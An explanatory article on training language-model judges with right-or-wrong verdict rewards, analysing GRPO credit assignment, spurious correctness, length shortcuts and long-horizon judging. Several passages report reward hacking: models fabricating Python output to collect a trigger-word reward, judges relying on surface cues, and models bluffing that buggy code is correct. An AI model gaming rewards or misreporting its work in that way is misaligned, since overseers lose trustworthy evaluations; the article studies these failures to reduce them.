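# Training language-model judges for long judgements with right-or-wrong feedback

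## What a trained judge does and what feedback it gets

A language-model judge is a language model trained or prompted to evaluate outputs, usually those of other language models. It reads one or more outputs, writes out its reasons, and then gives a decision. Papers also call it a generative reward model (GenRM or GRM) because developers often use its decisions as rewards to train another model.

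*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for the main causes of the French Revolution. Answer A lists an economic crisis, the inequality of the old regime, Enlightenment ideas and the cost of France's part in the American Revolution. Answer B attributes the revolution mainly to Louis XVI, a weak king who could not control the country. The judge writes that both answers are factually correct but picks A for its better structure, since it lists several connected causes. A is also recorded as the better answer.

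The judge's written reasons are its *rationale*. Its decision, "A is better", is the *verdict*, and the verdict recorded as correct is the *label*. Here the verdict matches the label. But a human reviewer of the same pair preferred A because B contains historical inaccuracies, which the judge had denied. Feedback that only compares the verdict with the label would score this judgement as fully correct.

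### Why developers use judges

People remain the reference standard for this kind of evaluation, but they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of model-based evaluation, notes that these limits matter most when evaluation has to run continuously during training or across a large public leaderboard. For *AgentHorizon* (2026), Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues built a test of judges for computer-use agents, which are AI systems that operate desktop software by clicking and typing. Their reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 pairings of an instruction with a screen recording, an average of 15 minutes each. At that pace, a training run that samples 64 attempts per task, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did for each mathematics question, would need 16 hours of review per task.

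Developers use judges to score benchmarks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that a judge that misclassifies even 10–15% of an agent's attempts can shift the rankings substantially. Developers also use judges for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several candidate answers and the judge picks the best.

A judge's most important job in training is to supply rewards. Developers have a *policy model* attempt a task and use the judge's verdict as the reward. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, does this with a judge that answers yes, partial or no, and counts only "yes" as success. On 100 attempts that people had also labelled, the judge agreed with them on 89% of verdicts about quality, 83% about faithfulness and 81% about utility. The paper regards this as reliable enough for training, and it may be, although nearly one in five utility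 verdicts differed from the human one. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that benchmark accuracy is a good guide to usefulness in best-of-N selection, but is necessary and not sufficient for a useful reward in reinforcement learning.

Developers generally use an ordinary program to check a model's work when they can. The training of *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open language model, used rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, and a judge for tasks that no rule could verify. *Yuan3.0 Flash* (2026) describes a similar split for another model. This still leaves many tasks to the judge. Lù and colleagues explain that scripts for computer-use tasks check things like the address of the final page, a database record or the contents of a file. This works when the task has one right end state, but it is difficult when a valid spreadsheet may list its records in any order, or when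 a logo can satisfy the request without matching a reference image pixel for pixel.

Tests miss some of what users want even from code, the standard example of checkable work. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that users want code to be maintainable as well as to pass its tests. They add that a single attempt at an agent task can run to millions of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), too many for quick human review. They also warn that convincing a judge is often easier than solving the task.

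A capable general model can judge from a prompt alone, but many developers train a dedicated judge. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the usual reasons in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*: a smaller trained model can outperform a larger prompted one, and it resists common biases better.

### Pairs, scores and reasons

The French Revolution example is a *pairwise* judgement, in which the judge sees two answers and says which is better. A *pointwise* judge sees one answer and scores it, or accepts or rejects it. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds in *J1*. Both judges are also given the instruction, and both return a rationale, along with a verdict from the pairwise judge or a score from 0 to 10 from the pointwise judge.

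A pairwise judge may change its verdict when the answers swap order, which is known as position bias. A pointwise judge avoids this because it scores one answer at a time, but it has to apply the same scale to every answer without another to compare it with. Scoring eight candidates takes eight pointwise judgements, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. *RankJudge* (2026) ranked judges by how well they told a good conversation from a flawed one. The two formats produced broadly similar rankings (a rank correlation of 0.81 on a sample of 100 pairs), but the pairwise format separated the judges more sharply.

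Pairwise labels can also train a pointwise judge. Whitehouse and colleagues had their judge score the two responses separately and rewarded it when the better response got the higher score. This is useful because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to score a single answer.

A judge that writes reasons also differs from the older *scalar reward model*, which reads an answer and outputs a number with no explanation. Developers usually fit scalar models to human preferences with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that A beats B depends on the difference between their scores:

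P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual complaint that these models overfit to patterns in the preference data and depend heavily on its size and coverage. A model that reasons in words can draw on what it learned before it was trained on preference pairs. It also produces a rationale that someone can inspect, although the French Revolution example shows that a readable rationale can be wrong.

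### Long work and long deliberation

Papers use "long-horizon" in two senses. In one, the work to be judged is long. The recordings in Lù and colleagues' test have a median of 121 steps, each with a screenshot and an action. In one 115-step recording, the person at the computer is told to make a logo with a triangle but draws a pentagon. The recolouring and export then go exactly as requested, so nearly everything the judge sees looks like success. The judge has to find the step where the shape appeared and compare the shape with the instruction.

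*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) describes an even more demanding version. For every step of an agent's attempt, its judge must work out which subgoal the step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point and whether the step makes progress towards it. The answers depend on what happened earlier, so the judge can't rely on the final state of the computer alone. Judges can face long records outside desktop tasks too. *LongRM* (2025) notes that the record of a research agent's search can exceed 10,000 tokens.

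In the other use, the judge's own deliberation is long. *Think-RM* reports that earlier judges wrote rationales of only a few hundred tokens, and it trains its judge to write thousands. One example is a short geometry problem about a triangle with corners at (0,0), (a,11) and (b,37), where the two candidate answers for the product ab are 315 and 363. The judge has very little to read, but before deciding it flags a possible error in its own working, tries another route (rotating one corner by 60 degrees), derives 315 and only then rejects 363.

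Either kind of length can occur without the other. The judgement of a long recording may depend on a single screenshot, once the judge has found it, and a two-line answer may need pages of working to check. From here on, a *long-horizon judgement* is one that needs many checks that build on one another, because the work is long, the deliberation is long, or both.

### Learning by imitation and learning by reward

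Developers train judges in two main ways, often one after the other. In *supervised training* they give the model finished judgements and train it to reproduce them token by token. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next. A probability of 0.5 costs about 0.69 and a probability of 0.9 about 0.11, so training pushes the model towards the given text. For a judge, the total has two parts:

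loss = −log P(rationale | the work) − log P(verdict | the work, rationale)

The finished judgements usually come from a stronger model, which is called *distillation*. For *Think-RM*, Hong and colleagues had an existing reasoning model judge each pair several times and kept the longest rationale whose verdict matched the label. *CARE-RL* (2026) took DeepSeek-V4-Pro's complete scoring records for 10,000 answers and trained a pointwise judge to reproduce them, including the grading standards.

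*Reinforcement learning* gives the judge no text to copy. The judge reads the work and samples its own rationale and verdict, a complete output that researchers call a *rollout*. A rule then scores the rollout, and training makes well-scored rollouts more likely. The usual rule is the *outcome reward*:

R = 1 if the verdict equals the label, otherwise R = 0

In *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026) call reinforcement learning on this reward the dominant approach to training judges. The approach is appealing because it needs only labels, which developers can generate. Whitehouse and colleagues made 22,000 labelled pairs without any human comparisons. For mathematics problems, they labelled a response as worse if it did not reach the known answer. For ordinary user requests, they had a model answer a distorted version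 of the request and labelled that response as worse.

Labels for long work are harder to get right. Lù and colleagues began with 850 recordings that people had made to satisfy a particular instruction, but dropped 327 of them as positive examples because reviewers raised concerns that nobody could resolve. Zhao, Hu and colleagues point out in *LRBench and Judge-R1* that human annotators may miss subtle flaws in long chains of reasoning. The outcome reward treats every label as correct, so a wrong label rewards the judge for the wrong verdict.

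### One group of eight rollouts

To turn rewards into changes in the model, most of this work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The judge produces a group of rollouts for the same input, and GRPO scores each one against the rest of its group. The result is the rollout's *advantage*:

advantage = (R − mean R of the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

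A positive advantage makes the tokens of a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, stresses that the advantage is relative to the other rollouts. A correct verdict gets a large advantage when the other rollouts were wrong and a very small one when nearly all of them were right.

Suppose a judge reads the two answers about the French Revolution eight times. Six rollouts choose A, which matches the label, and two choose B. With a reward of 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one, the mean reward is 6/8 = 0.75. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the standard deviation of such rewards as √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of correct rollouts. Here it is √(0.75 × 0.25) ≈ 0.433. The rationales below are invented for illustration.

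| Rollouts | What the rationale says | Verdict | R | R − mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | B overstates the role of Louis XVI | A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.577 |
| 4, 5 | Both are accurate, but A has better structure | A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.577 |
| 6 | A sounds more scholarly | A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.577 |
| 7 | B overstates the role of Louis XVI, but is easier to read | B | 0 | −0.75 | −1.732 |
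| 8 | B is more direct | B | 0 | −0.75 | −1.732 |

The first six rollouts get the same advantage, although three found the historical error, two denied that there was one and one relied on tone. The calculation doesn't use these differences. GRPO also gives every token in a rollout that rollout's advantage, although the change in a token's probability still depends on how likely the token already was. In rollout 6, the remark about tone gets 0.577, the same as the verdict. In rollout 7, the sentence that correctly identifies the error gets −1.732 because a wrong verdict followed it. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) adds that using one number for a whole sequence can make the updates noisier.

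If all eight rollouts had chosen A, every reward would have equalled the mean, and the judge would have learned nothing from the rewards on this pair, however good or bad the rationales were.

These numbers depend on the version of GRPO. *Think-RM* computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G, the number of rollouts, which gives 0.540 and −1.620 here. More importantly, the original method averages over the tokens of each rollout, so each token in a correct 200-token rationale gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct 2,000-token one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that this favours short outputs among the correct ones and long outputs among the wrong ones. It also objects to dividing by the standard deviation, because this gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Its variant, Dr. GRPO, divides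 by neither length nor standard deviation and would assign 0.25 and −0.75 in the example, though rollouts 1 and 6 would still get the same credit.

Many preference datasets also include a sentence or two from the annotator on why one answer is better, like the reviewer's comment about historical inaccuracies. These explanations are more informative than right-or-wrong feedback, but the outcome reward doesn't use them, as Hong and colleagues point out in their 2026 paper.

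## Why a correct verdict is weak evidence of sound reasoning

In the French Revolution example, the outcome reward gave six rollouts equal credit for a correct verdict, although only three of them had found the historical error. Wang and colleagues argue that pairwise judging often rewards unsound reasoning in this way, because the reward depends only on the final answer, and when a task allows very few final answers, unsound reasoning will often arrive at the right one.

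A task's *answer space* is the set of final answers it allows. A mathematics problem may have thousands of possible answers, and Wang and colleagues hold that a correct one strongly implies correct working. A pairwise verdict has only two possible answers, so by this argument *spurious correctness*, a correct verdict with an unsound or irrelevant rationale, should be common.

### What a correct verdict is worth as evidence

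Suppose that a share s of a judge's rationales are sound and the rest are unsound. Sound rationales lead to the correct verdict with probability a, and unsound ones with probability g (for "guess"). Then a share sa of all judgements is sound and correct, and a share (1 − s)g is unsound and correct. Among the correct verdicts, the unsound share is

P(unsound | correct) = (1 − s)g / (sa + (1 − s)g)

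As a hypothetical example, suppose the judge reasons soundly in 60% of judgements (s = 0.6) and sound reasoning gives the correct verdict 95% of the time (a = 0.95). If unsound reasoning amounts to picking one of two answers at random, g is 0.5. Then 57% of all judgements are sound and correct and 20% are unsound but correct, so about 26% of the correct verdicts (0.20/0.77) are spurious. If the task had a hundred equally tempting answers, g would be 0.01 and the spurious share would fall below 1% (0.004/0.574), even though the judge reasons equally well in both cases.

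| How unsound reasoning reaches its answer | g | Unsound share of correct answers | a/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two at random | 0.50 | 26% | 1.9 |
| Picks one of four at random | 0.25 | 15% | 3.8 |
| Picks one of a hundred at random | 0.01 | 0.7% | 95 |
| Follows a cue that matches the label 85% of the time | 0.85 | 37% | 1.1 |

The last column is the factor by which a correct answer raises the odds that the reasoning was sound. Those odds start at 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. A correct pairwise verdict raises them to 2.85 to 1, while a correct choice among a hundred possible answers raises them to about 142 to 1. If unsound reasoning guesses at random between two answers, the factor cannot exceed 2, even if sound reasoning is always right.

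A wrong verdict is much stronger evidence about the reasoning than a correct one. It multiplies the odds of sound reasoning by (1 − a)/(1 − g), here 0.05/0.5, so about 87% of the wrong verdicts in the example come from unsound reasoning. Wang and colleagues found the same asymmetry in real judges, whose incorrect verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques.

A verdict label also contains very little information. If the judge expects the label to be A with probability q, learning the label provides, on average,

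H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) bits

This reaches its maximum of one bit when q is 0.5 and drops to 0.29 bits when q is 0.95. Sampling more rollouts doesn't help, because one label determines every reward in the group. Once rollout 1 has chosen A and earned 1, we can work out the other seven rewards from those rollouts' verdicts. A rationale can go wrong in many ways. Hong and colleagues distinguish a judge's choice of criteria from how rigorously it applies them, and a single bit can't show which of the two was at fault.

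A large answer space makes blind guessing useless, but it doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. The argument depends on g, which the size of the answer space determines only when the guessing is blind. A language model solving a mathematics problem may instead recall the answer from its training data, or make two errors that cancel. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found reasoning errors in 3.5% to 51.8% of correctly answered problems, depending on the model and the benchmark.

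### The average still favours sound reasoning

Training can often reward unsound reasoning without making it more common. GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the mean for its group, which is 0.77 in the example. Sound rationales receive an average reward of 0.95 and unsound ones 0.50, so their mean advantages are +0.18 and −0.27, before any division by the standard deviation. Half of the unsound rollouts reach the correct verdict by chance and get an advantage of +0.23 each, but the other half get −0.77.

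Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove this in general. With a large enough group and some variation in its rewards, the mean advantages are

sound: (1 − s)(a − g)/σ  unsound: −s(a − g)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Sound reasoning comes out ahead whenever a exceeds g, however often guesses succeed.

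Their experiments support the theorem, though on mathematics problems rather than judging. They compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with a version trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. They counted an attempt as a success only if the answer was correct and a smaller model accepted the reasoning. On two recent years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained version stayed ahead even when each model had 1,024 attempts at a problem. In their own training run, the share of correct answers that had correct reasoning rose from the first steps but didn't reach 100%. After 180 steps, nearly every answer to the easier questions was correct, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. At that point, all the answers in most groups get the same reward, which leaves hardly any training signal to remove the flaws.

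Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rate or Fate?* by studying unreliable checkers. They define J as the rate at which a checker accepts good answers minus the rate at which it accepts bad ones. If "good" means a sound rationale and "bad" an unsound one, J is a − g. In their model of GRPO, the bad share shrinks towards zero when J is positive and grows when J is negative. When J is zero, the bad share drifts, regardless of the sample size. They describe noise as affecting the "rate" of learning and not its "fate". When they trained a small model to write Python with artificially corrupted rewards, the direction of learning reversed at about J = 0.

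Real training runs end, though, so the rate matters. Suppose someone had sorted a judge's rollouts into n sound and n unsound ones, and wanted to confirm from the rewards alone that the sound ones do better. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of √((a(1 − a) + g(1 − g))/n). For the true gap to be twice that error, the number needed of each kind is

n = 4 × (a(1 − a) + g(1 − g)) / (a − g)²

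With a = 0.95 and g = 0.5, n is about 6. The formula for n divides by the square of the gap between a and g, so shrinking the gap from 0.45 to 0.05 would multiply n by 81 if the numerator stayed the same. But the numerator also changes. With a = 0.95 and g = 0.90, n is 220, about 37 times as large, and with a = 0.55 and g = 0.50, it is about 800, or 135 times as large. "About 80 times" is therefore a rule of thumb for a ninefold smaller gap. Training is also harder than this test, because nobody sorts the rollouts beforehand, and rollouts on the same pair share a label and so provide less information than independent ones.

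Training removes unsound reasoning more slowly as less of it remains. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, if the checker sometimes rejects good answers, the share of unsound reasoning eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time. If the checker never does, the share falls in proportion to 1/t². Halving the remaining share requires twice the total training time in the first case and about 1.4 times in the second.

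### Random guesses and shortcuts

A single value of g does not capture the most important difference among unsound judgements. Some are guesses, and others follow a *shortcut*, a surface cue that lets the judge predict the label without doing the evaluation the task requires.

Suppose the 40% of rationales that are unsound split into 30% that are random guesses and 10% that are based only on which answer is longer, and that the longer answer is better 85% of the time. The mean reward is now 0.805, and the average advantages are +0.145 for sound reasoning, −0.305 for guessing and +0.045 for choosing the longer answer. Unsound reasoning as a whole still has a much lower average reward than sound reasoning (0.59 against 0.95), so Wen and colleagues' theorem holds. But training reinforces choosing the longer answer at this stage, because its average reward is above the group mean.

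The habit of following length loses its positive advantage once the guesses have disappeared and the average has passed 0.85. Training then removes it slowly, because it scores only 0.10 below sound reasoning. If sound reasoning were right only 80% of the time, as it might be on hard material, following length would score higher. Wen and colleagues acknowledge such exceptions, in which a bias from pretraining can be reinforced because it happens to give right answers.

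*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a judge using such cues. A user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100, and two OpenAI models compared the same two responses. The smaller model, o3-mini, preferred the response headed "Under 100 Characters". It credited that response with addressing the limit, without counting anything, and also credited its emoji. Its verdict was correct, but it gave none of the four reasons on the human expert's list. The larger model, o3, reached the same verdict and gave three of the four, including that the other response never mentions the product's name. If responses that claim to meet the requirements tend to be better in the training pairs, an outcome reward will teach a judge to rely on that claim.

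Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared how random reward errors and learnable cues affect training. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 and deliberately corrupted the rewards. When they randomly flipped the rewards for right or wrong answers, at rates of 20% and 50%, training mostly slowed down but ended near the same accuracy. They then rewarded any output that contained a particular word, even if the sum was wrong. When the word was "Certainly", the models began their answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, but stopped improving too early. When it was "python", the models learned to write Python-like code and make up its output, and accuracy fell to almost zero. The share of answers wrongly rewarded at the start did not predict which of these outcomes would occur.

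These were solvers with a faulty reward, whereas a judge's outcome reward may be perfectly accurate about the verdict. But Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that if the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, rewarding a correct answer reached through flawed steps is itself an error, a false positive. They conclude overall that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. They report 0.6% accuracy for the "python" run, compared with 85.6% with a clean reward, and 64.3% for the "Certainly" run. When a trigger word was rewarded only half the time, the solver did not exploit it at all.

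The damage in those experiments depended on how far the reward for the triggered behaviour exceeded the average and how common the behaviour was at the start. Length is a worrying cue on both counts because two responses almost always differ in length, and judges already tend to favour the longer one before training.

Even random errors can do more harm than Rad and colleagues' phrase suggests. The example's a of 0.95 and g of 0.5 give J = 0.45, the same as flipping 27.5% of rewards at random. The results in Gupta and Joshi's survey conflict on how harmful that much noise is. One model reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark after training with the rewards flipped for 40% of its questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, but another collapsed at 30%. Shen and colleagues flipped the rewards of individual responses and saw no meaningful learning from standard GRPO at 20%, but they report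 only the first 100 steps, so learning may only have been delayed for a long time. The results differ partly because the experimenters flipped different things. In another study in the survey, flipping the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while flipping the rewards of whole groups together did much less harm.

Shen and colleagues also show that a lucky success does the most damage in a lopsided group. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets an advantage of 2.65, against 0.577 for each correct rollout in the French Revolution group. If that one success was a guess, training reinforces the guess more strongly than anything else in the batch. Their remedy gives less weight to lopsided groups, and it beat Dr. GRPO by 2.2 to 2.5 points on mathematics benchmarks. The remedy may suit judges less well. A judge that tosses a coin will produce groups with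 three, four or five correct verdicts out of eight 71% of the time, and the method gives these balanced groups the most weight. It also assumes that errors are random, so it cannot detect a shortcut.

### Removing or rewriting questions that are easy to guess

Developers who train models on mathematics already try to keep g low. According to Wang and colleagues, they typically remove true/false and multiple-choice problems from the training set, or rewrite them so that the model has to fill in the answer. For example, "Is ab equal to 315 or 363?" becomes "What is ab?", which the model can't answer by picking one of two options at random.

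The rewriting is possible because the answer is 315 whether or not the options are listed. But "Which of these two accounts of the French Revolution is better?" can't be asked or answered without the two accounts. This is why Wang and colleagues say that the pairwise format is essential to the task and that developers can't drop or restructure it.

Allowing more possible verdicts can make a correct one somewhat stronger evidence of sound reasoning. Hong and colleagues mention judges with larger sets of verdicts, which may include ties, "unclear", or several degrees of preference. With five equally likely verdicts, a blind guess is right one time in five, and the spurious share in the example falls from 26% to 12%. This assumes that sound reasoning stays 95% accurate on a finer scale, which it may not, because people often disagree about fine distinctions. If its accuracy fell to 70%, the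 share would be 16%. A larger set of verdicts also doesn't help if a cue predicts the finer labels.

Another option is to ask for a verdict along with something that a program can check. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, had models say whether a Python function was correct or buggy. A model that answered "buggy" had to supply an input on which the function failed, and a program tested it. Guessing such an input is much harder than guessing the word "buggy". A test cannot show that a function is correct, so Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded every "correct" answer without checking it, to mimic bugs that real tests miss. A model that called a buggy function correct was therefore always rewarded.

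Suppose that on a buggy program the model gets reward b for bluffing and reward r for a working counterexample, and that its counterexamples work with probability p. It should learn to answer honestly when pr is greater than b. One of the models tested started with p = 0.735, so with equal rewards it would get more by bluffing. Across the experiments, which also covered logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. However, raising the reward for "buggy" can lead models to misjudge correct programs. At pr/b = 3, the two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct.

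Another experiment tested whether the average reward alone decides the outcome. On the logic puzzles, one scheme rewarded the honest verdict only when a checker accepted its proof. The other, a lottery, rewarded the honest verdict at random at the same initial rate. With pr/b at 0.95, all four runs with the checker lost most of their honesty and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs collapsed. The models trained with the checker got better at producing valid proofs, so their honest verdicts were rewarded more often. Under the lottery, better proofs did not increase the reward. An outcome reward on pairwise verdicts falls in between, because better reasoning increases the reward only to the extent that it raises accuracy above what guesses and cues achieve.

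### Requiring the same verdict in both orders

A remedy that takes fewer resources is to show the judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and reward it only if it chooses the better answer both times. A judge that guesses independently each time has a 1/2 chance of being right in one order and a 1/4 chance of being right in both. A judge that always picks the first answer is never rewarded. If a judge that reasons soundly makes errors independently in the two orders, it is right both times with probability 0.95² ≈ 0.90, and the spurious share in the original example falls from 26% to about 16%.

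A judge that prefers the longer answer chooses the same one in both orders, so if it is right 85% of the time with one order, it is right 85% of the time with both. In the mixture of sound reasoning, coin tosses and length, requiring a correct verdict in both orders lowers the mean reward from 0.805 to about 0.70, because guesses now fail more often. This raises the average advantage of the length habit from +0.045 to about +0.15. The gap in reward between the habit and sound reasoning also shrinks, from 0.10 to about 0.05. The requirement removes noise and position bias, but it can strengthen a shortcut that doesn't depend on order.

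The protection against guessing also depends on how the developer groups the rollouts. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training on yes/no questions, each shown in several presentations, with a reward that included a bonus for agreement between presentations. When all the rollouts in a GRPO group had the same presentation, their answers were compared with the same set of other answers, so the reward in each group could take only two values, one for "yes" and one for "no". After GRPO's scaling, the bonus made no difference. The experimenters made it count by putting all sixteen rollouts for a question, across its presentations, into one group.

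The same thing can happen to a judge. Suppose eight rollouts see the answers in the order A, B, and the developer checks all of them against one verdict from the order B, A. If that verdict is wrong, all eight get zero reward and the judge learns nothing from the group. If it is right, each rollout gets the same reward as it would under the ordinary outcome reward, so a guess again succeeds half the time. To reduce a guess's chance of reward to 1/4, the developer has to pair each rollout with a separate one from the other order.

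## What changes when the judgement is long

An outcome reward provides one bit of feedback whether the rationale is 200 tokens long or 4,000. Suppose 60 tokens of a 4,000-token rationale contain the check that exposes an error, and the rest restate the problem, confirm easy steps and format the answer. If the verdict is right, GRPO gives all 4,000 tokens the same advantage.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2026) describe this problem for agents in *What and When to Distill*. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, a typical attempt has a dozen actions, but only two or three of them change anything that matters.

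Given enough rollouts, the average reward would still favour a useful check over filler, just as it favours sound reasoning over guessing. But a long judgement contains more of the other things that influence the verdict, which makes the effect of any one check harder to detect.

### A careful judge that loses to a shortcut

Suppose a judge checks a 50-step solution one step at a time and passes it only if it finds no fault. It wrongly faults a sound step 2% of the time and catches a real error 90% of the time. Half the solutions are correct and half contain exactly one wrong step, and the judge's mistakes on different steps are independent. Then

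P(passes a correct solution) = 0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

P(fails a flawed solution) = 1 − 0.10 × 0.98^49 ≈ 0.96

The judge is right about 66% of the time overall, so it earns less reward than a judge that ignores the steps and follows a cue that is right 70% of the time. In the notation of the previous section, *a* has fallen below *g*, so training favours the unsound reasoning on average.

| Steps | Correct solutions passed | Flawed solutions failed | Overall |
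|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 92% | 87% |
| 20 | 67% | 93% | 80% |
| 40 | 45% | 95% | 70% |
| 50 | 36% | 96% | 66% |
| 100 | 13% | 99% | 56% |

False alarms cause the loss of accuracy. Even if the judge caught every real error, its accuracy at 50 steps would be only 68%. Requiring two faults before failing a solution doesn't help, because the judge then passes more flawed solutions as well as more correct ones, and overall accuracy stays at 66%. Careful checking becomes more accurate than the 70% cue once the false-alarm rate drops below about 1.6% per step, and its accuracy reaches 77% when that rate is 1%.

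The result also depends on how false alarms are spread across solutions and on what share of solutions are correct. A judge that misunderstands a solution may wrongly fault several of its steps, so false alarms probably cluster. If they came five at a time, in one solution out of five, the rate per step would still be 2%, but the judge would pass 80% of correct solutions and be right about 86% of the time overall. Even without clustering, careful checking would beat a cue that is 70% accurate on correct and flawed solutions alike if fewer than about 44% of solutions were correct, because the judge is much better at failing flawed solutions than at passing correct ones.

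Checking each suspected fault a second time would help most. If the judge counted a fault only when an independent second check agreed, false alarms would fall to 0.04% per step. Detection of real errors would also fall, to 81%, but overall accuracy would rise to about 90%. The extra work is small, since a correct solution produces one false alarm on average. The *Think-RM* judge did something similar on its geometry problem when it flagged a possible error in its own working and tried another method. The 90% figure is optimistic, though, because a model that has misread a step once may well misread it again.

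The same numbers show how length weakens the credit for a decisive check. A judge that never looks at the wrong step still fails a flawed 50-step solution 63% of the time, because it finds an imaginary fault somewhere else. These verdicts are spuriously correct, and the outcome reward pays for them in full. Looking at the wrong step raises the chance of a reward on a flawed solution of n steps by

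0.90 × 0.98^(n − 1)

This is 83 percentage points for five steps, 33 for 50 and 12 for 100.

### How judges err on long work

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a test of how desktop agents recover from mistakes, resembles the example because an attempt passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. The paper compares its judge with human reviewers on 80 tasks, giving the agent three attempts at each. The reviewers passed 20 tasks. The judge passed 15 of those and none of the others, so in all five disagreements it wrongly failed good work.

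Other judges err in the opposite direction. On the harder part of their desktop test, Lù and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, using tools to search each recording, accepted 71.8% of the valid recordings and rejected 90.0% of the failed ones. Qwen 3.6 27B, which received the whole recording at once, accepted 93.8% of the valid ones but rejected only 61.5% of the failed ones. Their average accuracies were fairly close, at 80.9% (the best result in the test) and 77.6%. But if they were used to assign rewards, GPT-5.5 would withhold the reward from more than a quarter of the successful attempts, while Qwen would reward nearly two in five failures.

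Qwen may be lenient because it judges whether a task looks finished, not whether it matches the instruction. When Lù and colleagues showed it the recordings without the instruction, it called 98.9% of them successful. Every recording shows someone completing a coherent task, but the failed ones show a slightly different task from the one in the instruction. Looking finished is probably a useful cue when agents fail by crashing or repeating the same steps, but it is useless here. Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake when it accepted a project update that had gone to the wrong Slack channel.

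With tools for searching the recording, GPT-5.5's average rose from 68.6% to 80.9%, but Qwen's fell from 77.6% to 70.4%. These comparisons changed all the software around the model, so they can't show which part helped or hurt.

*SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how a long recording affects a judge. The judge always received the screenshot that decided the case. Adding more screenshots from the same recording lowered its F1, a score that combines the share of its positive verdicts that are right with the share of true positives it finds. Adding noise images that took up the same number of tokens did not lower it. Length itself therefore seems to hinder the judge less than the amount of plausible but irrelevant material.

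Evidence from long documents is thinner. *LRBench and Judge-R1*, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, covers medical, legal and academic-review cases with more than 100,000 annotated instances. The labels record violations of six principles: logical correctness, factual consistency, bias and fairness, groundedness, helpfulness and harmlessness. Zhao and colleagues report that leading judges struggle to identify subtle reasoning errors in these long contexts. They trained Judge-R1 with reinforcement learning and let it search over several turns before deciding. It outperformed single-turn judges across all the domains and principles. That comparison alone can't separate the benefit of the training from that of the search.

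### Verdicts that never arrive

A judge that reasons at length may reach its token limit before it gives a verdict. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to compare pairs of answers. Its score on JudgeBench fell from 88.3 to 83.7 under a limit of 4,096 tokens, because some outputs never reached a verdict. If those outputs would otherwise have been right as often as the rest, they made up about 5% of all outputs.

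A benchmark score under such a limit depends on both how well a judge evaluates and whether it finishes in time. Raj and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a judge finishes under the same limit used in training.

Cutting off a rollout during training also penalizes its sound reasoning. If a rollout makes forty sound checks and is cut off before the forty-first, all of its tokens share the penalty for the missing verdict. Raj and colleagues gave +4 for ranking the two answers correctly and −8 for an output without a readable verdict. They chose −8 so that any output with a readable verdict would score higher than any output without one.

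This puts considerable pressure on the judge to write less. Suppose a long style of judging is right 90% of the time when it finishes, and a short style, which always finishes, is right 80% of the time. With a plain reward of 1 or 0, the long style earns more until about 11% of its rollouts are cut off. With +4 for a correct ranking, 0 for a wrong one and −8 for no verdict, that threshold falls to about 3.4%. The actual reward also included terms for how well the judge's scores were calibrated, which this calculation leaves out. A higher length limit removes some of the pressure but can make every rollout use more compute.

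### Dividing one verdict into several

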